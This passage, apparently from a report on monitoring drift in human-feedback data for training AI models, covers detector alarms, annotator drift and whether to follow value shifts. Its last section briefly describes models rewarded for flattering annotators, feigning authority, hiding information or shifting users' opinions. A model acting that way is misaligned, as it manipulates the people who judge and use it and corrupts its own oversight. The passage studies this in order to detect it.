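The calculation assumes that a review always finds the truth, but experience with software testing suggests otherwise. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, repeatedly measures how fast its software runs and uses a statistical test to flag changes for engineers to investigate. *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026) examined a year of these alerts, in 3,912 groups. The engineers had confirmed 56.3% of the groups and rejected 12.5% as false, so 18% of the groups with a verdict were false. The other 31.2% were still unresolved. One false alert took an engineer about four business days.

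Missed changes were harder to count. Only 6.8% of the groups included an alert that someone had added by hand after the system missed a change. But when 11 Mozilla engineers marked the changes in 174 series of measurements, the system found 57.7% of those changes. A team that counts only the misses it notices will greatly overestimate how many changes its detector finds.

The engineers also disagreed about what counts as a change. For 22% of the 5,781 changes they marked, no other annotator of the same series agreed, and for 24%, all of them did. Some engineers marked one or two changes per series on average, and others as many as 14. *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (Costa, Tucci and colleagues, 2026) reports high agreement, though with some subjectivity, among 14 experts who marked 1,500 series from Oracle, SAP and MongoDB. People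 who review shifts in human feedback have less to go on, because they can't measure a preference as directly as engineers can time a program. It would help to write down the smallest shift that matters before looking at any alarm. Mozilla's system does something similar by requiring both strong statistical evidence and a change of more than 2%.

In a survey of 12 Mozilla practitioners, 11 wanted to prioritize reducing missed alerts, while opinion was evenly divided on reducing false ones. Most had just seen a presentation on how many changes the system missed, which may have influenced their answers. One respondent said that a major regression must not be missed, but that missing a tiny one may be better than spending a lot of time on false alarms, which fits the cost formula.

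Too many alarms can make people give up on a system. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers who received thousands of alerts a day, went back to inspecting the data by hand, and missed important events, especially in smaller regions. When the alerts looked uninteresting, the reviewers could not tell whether the day was uneventful or the thresholds were wrong. A team that monitors human feedback could test for this problem by occasionally adding an artificial shift to a copy of the stream and seeing whether the detector and the reviewer both notice it.

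Better statistics only partly reduce the work of reviewing shifts. The database company MongoDB switched to a change-point method from a system whose tickets were mostly false positives. According to *Change Point Detection in Software Performance Testing* (2020), the new method found every regression the engineers were already tracking. Among ten other change points they checked, 40% to 80% were false, depending on how they counted the unclear cases. The sample was very small, and they deliberately left out changes already known to be real.

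At Mozilla, combining several detectors worked better than relying on one. Besbes and colleagues tested a rule that reported a change only if at least three of four methods agreed. It found 75% of the changes engineers had marked, and 86% of its reports matched a change marked by at least one engineer. These methods use data from both sides of a possible change, so teams that train on finished batches of feedback can use them. Combinations of detectors that process each measurement as it arrives did much worse.

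Mozilla's system also reruns the tests around a suspected change before it creates an alert. A system for monitoring human feedback could similarly have raters judge anchor items again as soon as the detector fires, and involve a reviewer only if the shift appears there too or affects a safety-critical question. Alarms that come only from a new mix of prompts would then go into a log instead of to a reviewer.

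### Finding the cause

The reviewer should begin with causes that are common and easy to check. If annotators judge the anchor items as they did before, people's judgments have probably not changed, and the reviewer can skip to checking the mix of prompts. If the anchor judgments have changed, the reviewer should compare earlier and new annotators under the same guidelines. Ideally, both groups judge the same items under both the old and new guidelines. These invented results show how to read the comparison.

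| Share favouring the cautious answer | Old guidelines | New guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier annotators | 60% | 61% |
| New annotators | 65% | 66% |

Five of the six points come from the change of annotators and one from the guidelines. The comparison is imperfect because earlier annotators may keep their old habits. It also requires the team to stay in touch with some of them after a contract ends.

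If the earlier annotators now disagree with their own past judgments under the same guidelines, something has changed within those annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish such changes, which working conditions can cause, from stable differences between annotators. The reviewer can look for longer working hours, tighter deadlines or lower pay. This check is much easier if the team keeps the order and response time of every label. The image dataset in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* includes both.

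Feedback may also shift because annotators' beliefs about the model have changed, even if what they want from it has not. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who trusts the car to drive perfectly may prefer the cliff road, and someone who doubts it may prefer the detour, although both want to arrive quickly and safely. In their human study, changing people's beliefs about an AI agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. Similarly, annotators who see a chatbot improve might start to favour bolder answers. Asking them how reliable they think the model is would help distinguish this from a change in values.

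Annotators' understanding of a word in the guidelines can also drift. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" means informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Repeating items does not reveal this, because each annotator can be consistent while judging a different quality. The reviewer has to ask annotators how they understand the criterion.

The reviewer then recalculates the share within each type of prompt, even if the anchor judgments have moved, because a new vendor often comes with a new mix of prompts. Any change that remains after these checks may be a value shift.

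There is good reason to consider that explanation last. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that in two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the preferred and rejected answers usually differ more in length, tone or writing style than in the values they express. A shift in such labels is therefore more likely to reflect a change in stylistic taste than in values.

People also often change their answers when their values have probably stayed the same. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Their analysis covers 404 participants who completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their own most common choice 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved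 more trade-offs. At those rates, two of a person's answers to the same question would differ roughly 10% to 30% of the time. A reviewer should therefore look for net movement in one direction, and not just count changed answers.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model of each participant's choices in each session. Some participants relied on fewer factors over time, such as a patient's age-related prospects or years on the waiting list, while others changed unpredictably. Using fewer factors could mean that someone had thought the matter through or had become bored. The team can't tell which from the choices alone, so it needs to ask for reasons.

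Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, holds when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does, and fits the person's related attitudes. A real change of values is unstable while it is happening, so a reasonable test is whether the new answers have settled. The same people should give them again some weeks later, when the questions are worded differently, and be able to explain what changed.

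| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| Anchor judgments are the same, but the mix of prompts has changed | Accept the new labels, keep the old ones, and reweight prompt types to match the intended use |
| New annotators differ from earlier ones under the same guidelines | Reweight the two groups, or correct for the difference in the reward model |
| Judgments moved because the team changed the guidelines | Restart on the affected prompts only |
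| Annotators misunderstood the guidelines | Hold the data back, repair the guidelines and collect new labels |
| Some annotators became tired or careless | Hold back their recent labels and repair the working conditions |
| Facts changed, or annotators learned more about the model | Accept the labels if the new beliefs are accurate, and replace outdated ones |
| The same people give settled new answers and can explain them | Hold the data back until someone decides whether to follow a value shift |

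Some of these steps are established practice in data annotation. Tseng and colleagues recommend that at least 5% of an annotator's items have known answers, that several people judge some of the same items, and that projects keep a permanent budget for monitoring. Slow drift calls for continuing annotation, they advise, while a sudden change, such as the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, may call for extra labels or a temporary return to human work. Items with known answers suit objective tasks. For subjective tasks, they suggest having several people judge an item independently and then discussing the results with them.

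The four triggers, the cost formula and the order of checks are proposals that combine standard statistics with lessons from other fields. No AI developer in the five cases above has described using them. The closest published practice is OpenAI's commitment, after the GPT-4o update, to block a launch over concerns about behaviour. That commitment applies to a finished model, not to the feedback that will train the next one.

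### Whether to follow a value shift

If a value shift is the best remaining explanation, more data will not determine what the model should do about it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this question in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They model a person as having a "cognitive state" that determines how they score an AI system's actions, and those actions can change the state. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best under every cognitive state the person could reach.

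Their main example is Bob, who can be in a natural state or a conspiracy theorist's state. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores the content at −100 and doing nothing at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores the content at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If the system scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that moment, three steps of conspiracy content total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while three steps of doing nothing total 30. The system therefore does best by making him a conspiracy theorist, although he objects at the start.

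Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count. Four of them give these results for Bob over three or more steps.

| Preferences that count | Bob starts in his natural state | Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each moment | Show him conspiracies | Keep showing them |
| Those he has at the end | Show him conspiracies | Keep showing them |
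| Those he had at the start | Leave him alone | Keep showing them |
| All of them, with doing nothing as the minimum standard | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

The last rule, ParetoUD, allows a course of action only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under the person's preferences in every reachable state. It seems to work best in Bob's case but has a drawback in a second example, in which Diana is tired and does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more of them, even for times when she will be tired again. Her scores are identical to Bob's, so ParetoUD also forbids the nudge. Many people would approve of the nudge and disapprove of the conspiracies, so no formula that uses only the scores can give the answer they want in both cases. Each of the eight rules either permits objectionable influence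 in some situation or is so cautious that the system does almost nothing.

This result matters for training on human feedback because every way of handling old labels gives some weight to earlier preferences relative to later ones. Forgetting and restarting favour the latest preferences. Pooling all labels mixes old and new preferences, weighting them arbitrarily by how many labels the team bought each month.

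The main argument for following current preferences is that people have to live with the model now. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that a system tied closely to historical preferences will become steadily more misaligned as culture, generations and circumstances change. This is a convincing reason to update a model at some point, but it doesn't show that the update must happen at once. If values took years to change, a few weeks of checking does little harm.

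Respect for people's autonomy supports both sides. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she tells it to order fast food anyway. The assistant must override either her current request or the plan she deliberately made for this situation. Her later request may be a moment of weakness, or she may have decided that the plan was too strict.

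One can argue for keeping earlier preferences because people often state them in a calmer moment, and because a system has less to gain from changing someone's mind if only their original views count. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related point that people have wants at several levels, and a snapshot may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. But an early snapshot can be wrong too. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user, Charlie, when he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

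Serving people's earlier preferences also doesn't remove every incentive to influence them. For example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that served only his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

Annotators are a small, paid group, so a real change in their values may not have happened among the people who use the model. Before updating the model to match such a change, a team should check that it also appears in a sample of users. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their framework to the combined preferences of a society but leave that work to others.

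Neither position is strong enough to apply to every question. For tone, length and the like, it seems reasonable to follow a shift once it has settled, since a mistake does little harm and the team can reverse it. For safety-critical questions, the earlier preferences should probably stay in force until a named person approves the change and records the reasons. This division is a judgment about how much harm mistakes would do, and requiring approval would sometimes delay a correct change.

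### When the model caused the change

A value shift is harder to accept if the model produced it. Carroll and colleagues note that standard RLHF resembles the rule that counts final preferences, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. Training can therefore reward a model for flattering annotators, feigning authority or hiding information if this wins them over. A model might also shift users' opinions over months. *Constructive Alignment* points out that checking whether a system satisfies people's expressed preferences cannot show whether it respects their choices or has shaped what they want.

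There is some early evidence of such effects. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that people and models learn from each other until a population becomes confident in false beliefs. As partial support, it reports that the variety of concepts in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, fell around the release of new model versions. But a new version may also attract different users or uses, so the fall does not show that anyone's beliefs changed.

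Collecting fresh labels may not correct a shift. If an annotator, Bob, has become a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracies in the next round of annotation, and the new reward model will learn that preference. A detector restarted at this point would not flag a shift, because the feedback would now be stable. The dated reference may be the only record of what people wanted before.

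Carroll and colleagues define influence as a difference from how preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. A team cannot observe how they would have developed, but it can compare heavy users of the model with people who rarely use it. Both groups judge the same anchor items at the start and end of a period. If general opinion has changed, both groups' judgments should shift, whereas a shift only among heavy users would suggest that the model influenced them. To detect a six-point difference between the two groups' shifts four times out of five, each group would need to judge about 1,180 items on both dates. Heavy users may differ in other ways that affect how their views develop, so randomly giving some users an older version of the model would provide stronger evidence.

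A shift caused by the model is not necessarily bad, since the model may have taught people something true. Carroll and colleagues discuss two tests from philosophy. Paul and Sunstein would accept an influence if the person judges afterwards that it left them better off. Pettigrew objects that manipulation can change that judgment, so he asks for the person's agreement both before and after. His stricter test is useful for feedback because a team with a dated reference has labels from both times. In the running example, 60% of the earlier labels and 66% of the later ones favour the cautious answer, so the majority preference is the same and only its strength differs. If the share fell from 60% to 40%, the majority would switch to the other answer. When the model is a likely cause of such a reversal, the team should keep the new labels out of training and investigate what the model has been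 telling people.
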